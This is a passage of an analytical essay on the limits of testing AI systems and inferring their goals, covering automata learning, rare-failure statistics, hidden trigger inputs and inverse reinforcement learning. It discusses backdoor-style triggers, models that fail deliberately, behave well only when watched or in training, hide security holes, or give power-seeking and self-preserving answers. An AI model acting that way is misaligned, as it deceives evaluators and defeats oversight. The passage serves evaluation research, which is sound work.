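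The learner keeps a table with a row for each input sequence and a column for each continuation it has tried. It treats two sequences as leading to the same state if their rows match. Once every one-step extension of a known state also matches a known state, the table describes a complete machine, and the learner proposes that machine. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner makes at most n proposals for a machine with n states. The number of membership queries is polynomial in n, in the number of possible inputs and in the length of the counterexamples.

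The learner can work out the combination lock this way because the teacher supplies the code. After a few tests in which the lock stays shut, the learner proposes a one-state machine that never opens. The teacher replies that this is wrong and gives a sequence that opens the lock, say 4719. The learner can then work out all five states with about 200 more membership queries. The learner would also get the ten-token trigger from the teacher.

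An evaluator testing a black box has no such teacher. Larrauri and Bloem describe equivalence oracles as largely impossible to obtain for black boxes, so in practice people use tests instead. The W-method again requires a limit on the number of states. Random sampling, which Angluin (1988) compares with equivalence queries in *Queries and Concept Learning*, needs no such limit but can only show that the proposed machine is probably right about most inputs.

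### Being right without knowing it

E. Mark Gold asked in 1967 what a learner can achieve with unlimited data and no teacher to confirm its guesses. The learner receives data one piece at a time and guesses after each piece. It identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

By this standard, an evaluator can identify any finite-state machine that can be reset. The evaluator lists all such machines in order of size and runs every input sequence, shorter ones first. After each test, the evaluator guesses the first machine on the list that agrees with all the results so far. If the true machine is number 5,000, the tests will eventually rule out every earlier machine that behaves differently, and from then on the guess will always be right.

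But the evaluator can't tell when this has happened. The first guess, that the padlock never opens, is already correct for a dummy, but for a real padlock it can fit thousands of test results before the right combination refutes it. Until then, evaluators testing the two padlocks have identical records. Gold contrasted identification in the limit with a stricter standard, finite identification, in which, as the Wikipedia article *Language identification in the limit* explains, the learner has to announce after finitely many steps that it is right. A certificate needs finite identification, which Moore's theorem rules out for finite-state machines of unknown size.

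Gold's best-known result is negative, but it applies to a learner that sees only examples that belong to a language and never learns what doesn't belong. Suppose the language is either some finite set of the strings a, aa, aaa and so on, or all of them. An adversary can repeat "a" until the learner guesses that the language contains only "a", then add "aa" until the learner guesses those two, and continue in this way. The adversary ends up presenting every string, and the learner never settles on a guess. An evaluator who can choose inputs and recognise bad outputs doesn't face this problem.

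### Assumptions that extend a test to untested inputs

Several assumptions would let a finite set of tests settle how a system always behaves. An evaluator could assume that the system has no more than a given number of states, that it is smooth, so that similar inputs get similar outputs, or that its policy is simple. Black-box tests can refute such assumptions but can't confirm them. For example, a machine's responses can prove that it has at least 40 states, but they can't rule out more. Tests can also reveal that a system reacts sharply to some small change, but they can't rule out a sharper reaction elsewhere. The evaluator has to justify the assumption in some other way, such as by examining the system's design or code.

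A deployed language model's design limits its number of states, but that limit is at least the number of possible full contexts, which has about 470,000 digits. The number of tests the W-method requires grows exponentially with the number of extra states. A much smaller machine might reproduce a large model's behaviour exactly, but no one seems to have proved this for any such model.

Relying on smoothness works well for systems with a few numerical inputs. Suppose a safety score never changes by more than 0.01 when every input moves by at most 0.01. If tests are spaced 0.02 apart along each input and all score at least 0.01 above the minimum safe score, every point between them is safe too. This takes about 310 million tests for five inputs that each range from 0 to 1, and about 10<sup>1699</sup> for a thousand such inputs. White-box tools such as α,β-CROWN avoid testing so many points by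 bounding the output over a whole region, but they don't yet scale to large language models.

Text is harder, because adding "not" to a prompt should sometimes reverse the answer. A weaker kind of smoothness would still help. If a four-digit padlock gives slightly whenever a digit is right, a thief needs at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000. Similarly, if each correct token of a ten-token trigger visibly changed the assistant's output, 500,000 prompts would be enough to find the trigger. Some triggers in real networks may produce these partial signals, but nothing guarantees that they all do.

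It would help if the policy were simple, because there are only finitely many short programs. If the evaluator knows that some program of at most b bits computes the policy, it is enough to test one input for each misbehaving program within that limit, chosen so that the program misbehaves on it. Such a set of tests always exists, but no algorithm can find one for every b, for reasons closely related to Rice's theorem.

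But triggers are simple too. A ten-token string takes about 156 bits, or 20 bytes, and the instruction to look for it needs little more. A limit on program length would therefore have to be almost exact to exclude the trigger. Evaluators could instead assume that training always finds the simplest policy that fits the data. This would rule out unnecessary triggers, but a simple rule can still be the wrong one, as it was for the CoinRun agents. The only limit on length that comes directly from a model's design is the size of its files. That limit is far too loose to exclude a 20-byte trigger, since the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

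## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

An evaluator who accepts a small chance of being wrong can draw a conclusion from random tests without knowing how many states the system has or how many prompts exist. The conclusion depends on the number of tests and whether they resemble real use.

Suppose the coding assistant fails on a fraction p of tasks, and the company draws its test tasks independently from the same source as the real ones. The chance that the assistant passes all n tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−pn</sup>. This chance falls below 5% once pn exceeds ln 20, or about 3. So after n tests with no failures, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

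For 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%. An assistant at that limit would write about 30 vulnerable programs in 10,000 uses and 300,000 in 100 million. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the company would need 300 million clean tests, or three for every use. Even then, an assistant at the limit would have a 63% chance of failing at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, the company would need 5.8 billion clean tests.

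The 95% describes the test's reliability, not the probability that this particular assistant is within the limit. That probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand. A company that tests 20 assistants, each of which fails on 0.3% of tasks, should expect one of them to get a perfect score.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive, because it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance that a given critical system fails somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

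Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. A system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

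Developers usually fix each bug they find and carry on testing, which lowers the failure rate, but reaching a very low rate this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the falling failure rates of six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input had dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% over six bug fixes. The trend implied that the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The times are so long because common bugs show up early, leaving the rare ones to be found. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

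Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can run tests quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Language models partly fit this exception, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. But somebody also has to judge each output, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing it. For the coding assistant, that would mean checking 300 million programs for security holes.

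Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after seeing no failures. If the evaluator starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If we count tasks instead of hours, an assistant that has passed 1,000 tests has a 9% chance of completing 10,000 uses without a failure, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing 100 million.

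An evaluator who starts out more confident would get better odds, but that confidence has to come from something other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible sources, including the developer's track record. If a developer's last eight products all met the requirement, and the evaluator had no prior opinion of the developer's methods, the chance that the ninth product meets it is 9/10. This is far too low for an aircraft, and a long test without failures improves it only modestly. They concluded that no existing method could validate such extreme reliability in complex software. Some complex software does turn out to be that reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but people knew this only from years of using them.

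*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the committee behind IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three fails if the test tasks come from a different source than the real ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly. Suppose a model misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs, which make up a fraction ε of the tests and at least a fraction δ of real use. Each output has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (a complete failure), and L is the gap between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. In real use, then, the model's average loss is higher than a safe model's by at least δL. Srivastava proves that however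 an evaluator estimates this average from m random tests, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

The proof compares a safe model with one that has the trigger. The two behave identically on every input except the trigger, and a coin toss decides which one the evaluator gets.

1. With probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, none of the tests contains a trigger. The results then look the same for both models.
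2. The evaluator's estimate has to fall on one side or the other of the midpoint between the two models' true losses. When the results look the same, it falls on the wrong side half the time.
3. The true losses are at least δL apart, so an estimate on the wrong side is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying δL/2 by a half and by (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> gives the bound.

A more direct argument doubles this bound. When the two models' results look the same, both models get the same estimate, so the two errors add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2.

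Suppose a trigger appears in one test in a million and in one real use in ten, and the evaluator runs 100,000 tests. The chance that every test misses the trigger is about 90%. If every triggered output is a complete failure, L is 1 and the expected error is at least 0.1/4 × 0.905, or about 0.023. After 100,000 clean tests, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.00003. The lower bound on expected error is about 750 times that limit, and the model fails on 10% of real uses.

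Such a trigger can arise by accident. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows all winter. The coding assistant might work badly with a programming framework that becomes popular a year after the tests. A system that chooses when to fail could also deliberately create the same gap between testing and use.

If the trigger for a failure appears in a fraction ε of tests, the evaluator needs about 3/ε tests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. This is the rule of three, solved for the number of tests. In Srivastava's example, a trigger that appears in one test in 1,000 requires 2,996 tests. But the evaluator doesn't know ε, and passing every test limits only how common the trigger can be in testing.

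To limit δ as well, the evaluator has to assume something about how much real use can differ from the tests. If no input is more than K times as common in use as in testing, then the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in testing, and n clean tests limit it to 3K/n. With K = 100, 100,000 clean tests still give a limit of 0.3%. In the example above, K is at least 100,000, so the formula gives a limit of at least 300%, which rules out no failure rate at all.

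Srivastava also considers an adaptive evaluator, who picks each input in the light of earlier results. The proof makes this freedom useless by scattering the triggers with a random hash function, so that any new input has probability ε of being a trigger, however the evaluator picks it. The chance that m tests find one is then at most mε, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

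This bound contains ε where the earlier one had δ. The hash function makes the triggers as rare in real use as in the tests, so on average they add only εL to the loss. With the numbers from the example, the bound is about 0.0000002, which is 100,000 times smaller than before. Even a bound this small matters if one failure would be catastrophic, since a one-in-a-million failure happens about 100 times in 100 million uses. But the theorem doesn't show that an evaluator who chooses the inputs will overlook a failure that is common in use.

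That can happen only if real users favour the trigger in a way the evaluator can't guess. For example, one customer in ten might paste in the same secret ten-token string. Srivastava uses cryptography to prove a separate theorem about a case like this.

The paper's last result concerns white-box access. Suppose the evaluator has a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the trigger is active. Srivastava measures its quality by γ, which is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it clears, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one has γ = 0. To estimate the average loss in use to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, the paper asks for

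(18/(γ<sup>2</sup>r<sup>2</sup>)) ln(12/η)

samples from testing and as many from real use. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an accuracy of one percentage point and η = 5%, that comes to about 1.5 million of each. The rarity of the trigger in testing doesn't affect the number.

But this evaluator has samples of real use, which the black-box evaluator lacked. Anyone who has such samples and can judge the outputs doesn't need a probe, because averaging the losses on about 18,500 samples gives the same accuracy. This evaluator also has to know the probe's error rates, and it is hard to measure how often a probe catches a trigger that nobody has found yet.

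The derivation also contains a mistake. The formula that corrects the loss estimates for the probe's errors omits the share of inputs the probe flagged, so it doesn't remove the bias. For the same probe and a model that fails completely on the 10% of uses that contain the trigger and never otherwise, the formula gives an average loss of 1.2% instead of 10%, even with unlimited samples of real use. The paper's separate estimate of how often the trigger occurs is correct.

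### Searching for failures

Evaluators can search for failures instead of testing at random. They can write prompts designed to cause trouble, or have a program adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves. If a search triggers a failure on one try in 100 instead of one in a million, 300 tries give a 95% chance of finding it.

A search for failures can also yield a failure rate through importance sampling, as Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The evaluator draws inputs from a distribution that favours failures, then weights each failure by the probability of its input in ordinary use divided by its probability in the search. Suppose the search makes each failing input ten million times more likely than in ordinary use, and 100 of 1,000 tests fail. Each failure counts as one ten-millionth of a failure, so the estimated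 failure rate is 10<sup>−8</sup>. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million tests to produce a single failure.

This works only if the evaluator can calculate both probabilities and the search reaches all the main ways of failing. A search that keeps finding the same way of failing will usually underestimate the rate. Without the weights, a search doesn't produce a rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

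Search helps most when near misses can be detected, as with the padlock that gives slightly at each correct digit. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data into 256 bits, and the "failure" is one particular hash. Finding an input that produces this hash is computationally infeasible, but its probability is easy to estimate because the outputs look random and there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible ones. So an evaluator may be able to estimate how often a failure happens without being able to find an example.

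Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that short prompts can bring out some very improbable behaviours. They treat a model as a mixture. With a small probability α, its text comes from a badly behaved component, and otherwise from a well-behaved one. If the prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad component, each sentence is evidence that the bad component is producing the text, and the model continues accordingly. On average, a sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by at least e<sup>β</sup>, where β measures how much the two components differ. The number of sentences needed is therefore about

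(1/β) ln(1/α)

plus a smaller term that depends on how completely the bad component has to take over. If α is one in a billion and β is 7, the main term is three sentences. Someone sampling from the model without a prompt would need about a billion tries.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and fed sentences from the copy to the original. The original became disagreeable too after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. A protective instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

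The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that has a finite probability, but the theorem is narrower. It requires the bad component to behave badly after every possible prompt, and its text to remain distinguishable from the good component's however long the text gets. A malicious persona might meet these conditions, but an assistant that fails at random on one task in a million doesn't, because one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

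The theorem also limits only the length of the prompt, not the work of finding it, and a short prompt can still be hard to find, as the ten-token trigger is. Wolf and colleagues could construct their prompts because they had a model that already showed the bad behaviour. An evaluator who doesn't know what to look for has no such model.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three tiny language models with one to four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model ranked a particular token first on a random input. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true frequencies and picked tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. Each method then got 65,536 runs, usually too few to see even one failure by ordinary sampling.

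Two kinds of importance sampling did best. The next best method records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This lets 65,536 runs stand in for about four billion. The method never searches for a failing input, and Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because they might work where search is hopeless.

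Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton used the true frequencies to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which a real evaluator couldn't do. Without the adjustment, the search methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method pushes the internal activity towards the failure in stages and multiplies their probabilities. On the same three models, it was less biased than recombination but more erratic from token to token. Recombination still scored best when they penalised underestimates heavily, as an evaluator worried about catastrophes might.

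Jones and colleagues tested full-sized models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour. This probability can be well above zero even if the first answer is harmless. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions.

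Most of their queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of 50, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

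They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under the worst of up to 90,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. These forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

These forecasts go beyond the rule of three by assuming that the worst queries in real use are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. An all-or-nothing trigger breaks this assumption, because testing queries without the trigger provides no evidence of it. Jones and colleagues also assumed that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

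Newer work holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random choice of words leads to a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers the model's internal activity towards harmful answers and then applies importance weights. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for probabilities around 10<sup>−4</sup>.

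Yang and colleagues instead alter the model's weights to make the failure common, then correct for this in their estimate. They tried the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 10<sup>−9</sup>, in models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than 10<sup>−7</sup>, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of altering the weights. On the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for such rare events were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. A failure rate of one in 100 million might therefore be estimated at anywhere from one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion.

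All these methods start from a known prompt or a known source of inputs, so on their own they don't close the gap between testing and use. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a source broad enough to give every input that could occur in use at least some small probability. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe on that source would cover even a model that behaves well only while it seems to be in training. But the estimate would have to reach extremely small probabilities. A particular trigger has a probability of about 10<sup>−47</sup> among random ten-token prompts, and the experiments described here stop at about 10<sup>−9</sup>.

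## Can an agent's goals be read off its behaviour?

Suppose the evaluator obtains the system's whole policy, so that no untested input remains. The evaluator can then, in principle, settle any claim about what the system does, but still has to work out what the system is trying to achieve.

Researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and a program looks for the policy that earns the most reward. In the inverse problem, a researcher has the policy and looks for the reward function. Most of this research is about learning what people want by watching them, but the same mathematics applies when the agent is a machine.

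### Many rewards fit one policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000 that behaviour never singles out one reward function. A reward of zero for everything fits any policy, because every policy is then equally good.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general result. A policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R, one per state, exactly when every action a satisfies

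(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0

Here P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> are tables of the probabilities of moving between states, under the policy and under the action. Later rewards count for less because a reward n steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>n</sup>, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The formula means that in every state, the policy's choice must lead to at least as much future reward as any alternative. Because these conditions are inequalities, they usually leave a region of possible rewards. For example, the can-collecting robot's choice to recharge when its battery is low shows only that its reward function penalises being rescued more than losing two-thirds of a can.

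Some of the remaining reward functions look very different from each other. Suppose a coding agent has an untested draft. It can submit the draft for 4 points, or run tests, which loses 1 point, and then submit the tested version for 10. With γ = 0.9, submitting at once is worth 4 and testing first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the agent tests first.

Now give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for each step from s to s′ by adding

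γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the tested draft have a potential of 20 and every other state a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the untested draft | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Run the tests | −1 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 17 |
| Submit the tested draft | 10 | −20 | −10 |

Testing first is now worth 17 + 0.9 × (−10), which is still 8, and submitting at once is still worth 4. The original rewards penalised testing and favoured submitting good code. The new ones do the opposite, yet the agent behaves exactly as before. It can't exploit the change, because it loses whatever it gained by entering a state when it leaves. If it held on to the tested draft to avoid the −10, it would lose 2 points at every step.

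This trick is called potential shaping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies for every potential in every environment with the same discount rate.

### Watching the agent in other environments

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Experimental ambiguity arises because the evaluator has watched the agent in too few environments. Representational ambiguity would remain even if the evaluator had watched the agent in every environment.

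The robot's rescue penalty is a case of experimental ambiguity. Suppose an experimenter knows all the robot's other rewards and can change the risk that searching on a low battery drains the battery completely. The robot recharges instead of searching once this risk passes 40% if the penalty is 1, or about 0.2% if the penalty is 300. The experimenter can halve the range of possible penalties with each new environment and soon has a good estimate.

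Amin and Singh prove that this works in general for an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities, and that a small (logarithmic) number of environments is enough. The experiments can't determine the reward's unit and zero point. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each never changes which behaviour is best. The experiments also can't rule out an all-zero reward, since an indifferent agent might by chance act like one that cares what happens. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to be right only about agents that aren't indifferent.

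This is compatible with potential shaping, which changes more than the unit and the zero point yet preserves optimal behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states alone and let the discount rate vary, whereas potential shaping attaches rewards to steps between states and is designed for one discount rate. If γ falls to 0.4, the coding agent with the original rewards gets 4 for submitting at once and 3 for testing first, so it stops testing. With the new rewards, testing first is worth 13, so it keeps testing.

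In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove this formally for agents that earn a bonus for being unpredictable. Such an agent picks better actions more often but never picks one action every time, and the probabilities of its choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. With a bonus of standard size, an agent that picks one action 73% of the time and another 27% of the time values the first one point more than the second.

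Even so, many reward functions can fit one policy in one environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, the evaluator has 40 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards. Cao and colleagues show that the evaluator can assign any long-run value to each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit both those values and the policy.

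A second policy for the same rewards, under a different discount rate or different transition probabilities, can remove this freedom. If the two settings differ enough that a certain system of linear equations has only trivial solutions, the rewards are determined up to an additive constant. The known size of the bonus fixes their unit. But an evaluator with a finite number of observations always has some error in the estimated probabilities, and if the equations barely meet the condition, small errors in those estimates can produce large errors in the rewards.

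An evaluator can easily put an AI system into new simulated environments, but usually can't change how heavily a finished model discounts future rewards. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues the same rewards in both settings and acts optimally, apart from the known randomness.

### What different kinds of data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what remains undetermined about a reward function even with unlimited data of a given kind, such as data from watching an agent or from asking for comparisons between examples of behaviour.

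| Unlimited data about one environment | What stays open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that shows all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A policy with a known kind of randomness | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least the unit, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
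| Error-prone comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and the rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-prone comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

A judge's comparisons can reveal more when the judge makes mistakes. Perfect comparisons show only which of two examples is better, but if the judge errs more often when the examples are close in value, the error rate also shows how much better it is. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly and the judge repeats each comparison without limit.

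Much of this ambiguity is harmless to a developer who wants a reward function for training a new agent in the same environment, since most of the candidates would produce an optimal policy. It matters more to an evaluator who wants to predict what a system will do in a new environment. Suppose that half of an agent's code changes pass review. Rewards of 10 for passing and −10 for failing then average zero, the same as no reward at all, so an evaluator can't tell from the agent's behaviour which reward function it has. If a new reviewer passes 90% of changes, the first average rises to 8 while the second stays at 0, and the agent's behaviour may depend on which reward function it has.

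Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action taken in a given state has different outcome probabilities in a new environment, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include ones that give that action any average reward, however high or low. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome. The result undercuts the main reason for establishing what an agent's goals are.

### Agents that may be bad at getting what they want

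All these theorems assume that the agent is optimal or departs from optimality in a known way. People's errors are often systematic, and a method that treats all errors as random will mistake a bad habit for a preference.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to work out which reward function and planner produced it.

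Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. This explanation seems contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, as a scientist normally would, doesn't solve the problem.

They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof goes like this:

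1. Any pair that fits the policy can be used to generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into a pair that fits it. One such pair has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the policy. Another has a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. A third has a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
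3. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be.

Depending on the pair, the coding agent wants nothing and tests its code out of habit, wants to do exactly what it is doing at each moment, or always picks what it hates most.

Another unwelcome pair combines the true reward function multiplied by −1 with a planner that multiplies the rewards by −1 again and then acts as the true planner would. This pair produces the same policy as the true one. For example, a chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but always chooses the moves that are worst for that goal. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length.

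These results hold only for programming languages in which such operations are short. Somebody could contrive a language in which the true pair is a single symbol and all the others are enormously long. In ordinary languages, simplicity does not rule out the degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it favours them over the true one. They argue that a realistic account of a human has to specify the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, the pair with both signs reversed is about as simple as the true one. Taking running time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

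The theorem leaves open whether goals can be known. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer goals from behaviour.

### How much this matters for AI systems

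The proof doesn't depend on the agent being human, so it covers AI systems too. But all the pairs that fit a policy predict the same actions in every situation the policy covers, including situations that have never come up. An evaluator who had the whole policy could predict the system's behaviour without choosing between the pairs.

The choice between these explanations matters when the system's competence changes and its goals don't. Suppose an assistant writes vulnerable code on 1% of tasks. Its goal might be to write only secure code, in which case the holes are mistakes, or its goal might be to leave a few holes, and it is good at doing so. A more skilful version would leave fewer holes in the first case, but in the second it might leave just as many and hide them better. If a model always helps only because it has harmful goals and plans backwards, an upgrade that corrected its planning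 would make it always harm. This is a practical concern because companies often retrain their models and give them better tools.

Developers also know things about a model that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't know about a person. They chose the training data and the training reward, and they can examine copies saved during training. If training rewarded a model for winning at chess, it would be odd if the model had learned both to want to lose and to choose moves that work against that goal. But this reasoning relies on an assumption about how training shapes goals, and even with that assumption it may not identify the right goal. The developers of the CoinRun agents knew the training reward exactly, and the agents still learned the wrong goal.

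A developer can also measure competence separately. If an assistant spots a certain kind of security hole whenever a user asks it to look, it is less likely to leave such holes in its own code by mistake. This test adds no information beyond the full policy, which already includes the assistant's answers to such requests. It helps only if the evaluator assumes that an ability shown in one task is available in another. That assumption is much weaker than assuming optimal behaviour, and it is usually plausible.

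An evaluator with white-box access can also look for an agent's goals in its code, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She might want his money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. Either goal could explain the call, though they are opposites. If Alice were a program, her code would show which goal she had, because one version estimates the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, and the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they don't. This works only if variables with names like "probability of winning" mean what they seem to mean, and the parts of a neural network don't have such names.

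Some evaluators can avoid the problem, because they can check whether a policy is good by human standards without recovering the system's own reward function. Inferring a system's goals is harder still when it behaves well to please whoever is watching, because its policy may then be better evidence of the observer's goals than of its own.

### Inferring the goals of language models

Several groups have tried to recover reward functions from language models, usually ones trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a separate reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

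For this kind of training, the answer is almost a formula. If training works perfectly, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = β ln(π<sub>trained</sub>(y|x) / π<sub>original</sub>(y|x)) + c(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. If training made one answer 7.4 times as likely and left another's probability unchanged, the first has a reward 2β higher. The evaluator can't find c(x), because a bonus for every possible answer to a prompt would change nothing.

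Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimate this reward from samples alone. They train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the original model. To check the method, they trained versions of Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and then estimated the rewards. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of pairs of answers. They then trained new copies of the original model on the recovered rewards. When GPT-4 compared the copies' answers with those of the models they were meant to reproduce, it preferred the copies' answers 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

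In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They paired short completions from a model trained to be less toxic with completions from the same model before that training, and looked for a weighted sum of text features that would score the less toxic model's completions higher. They fed in the data in five rounds and checked that the distribution narrowed each time. When they repeated the exercise for helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

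The most revealing result came from training on the inferred rewards. The model trained on the first-round reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. So a reward function can describe a model's behaviour fairly well and still produce quite different behaviour when another model optimises it strongly.

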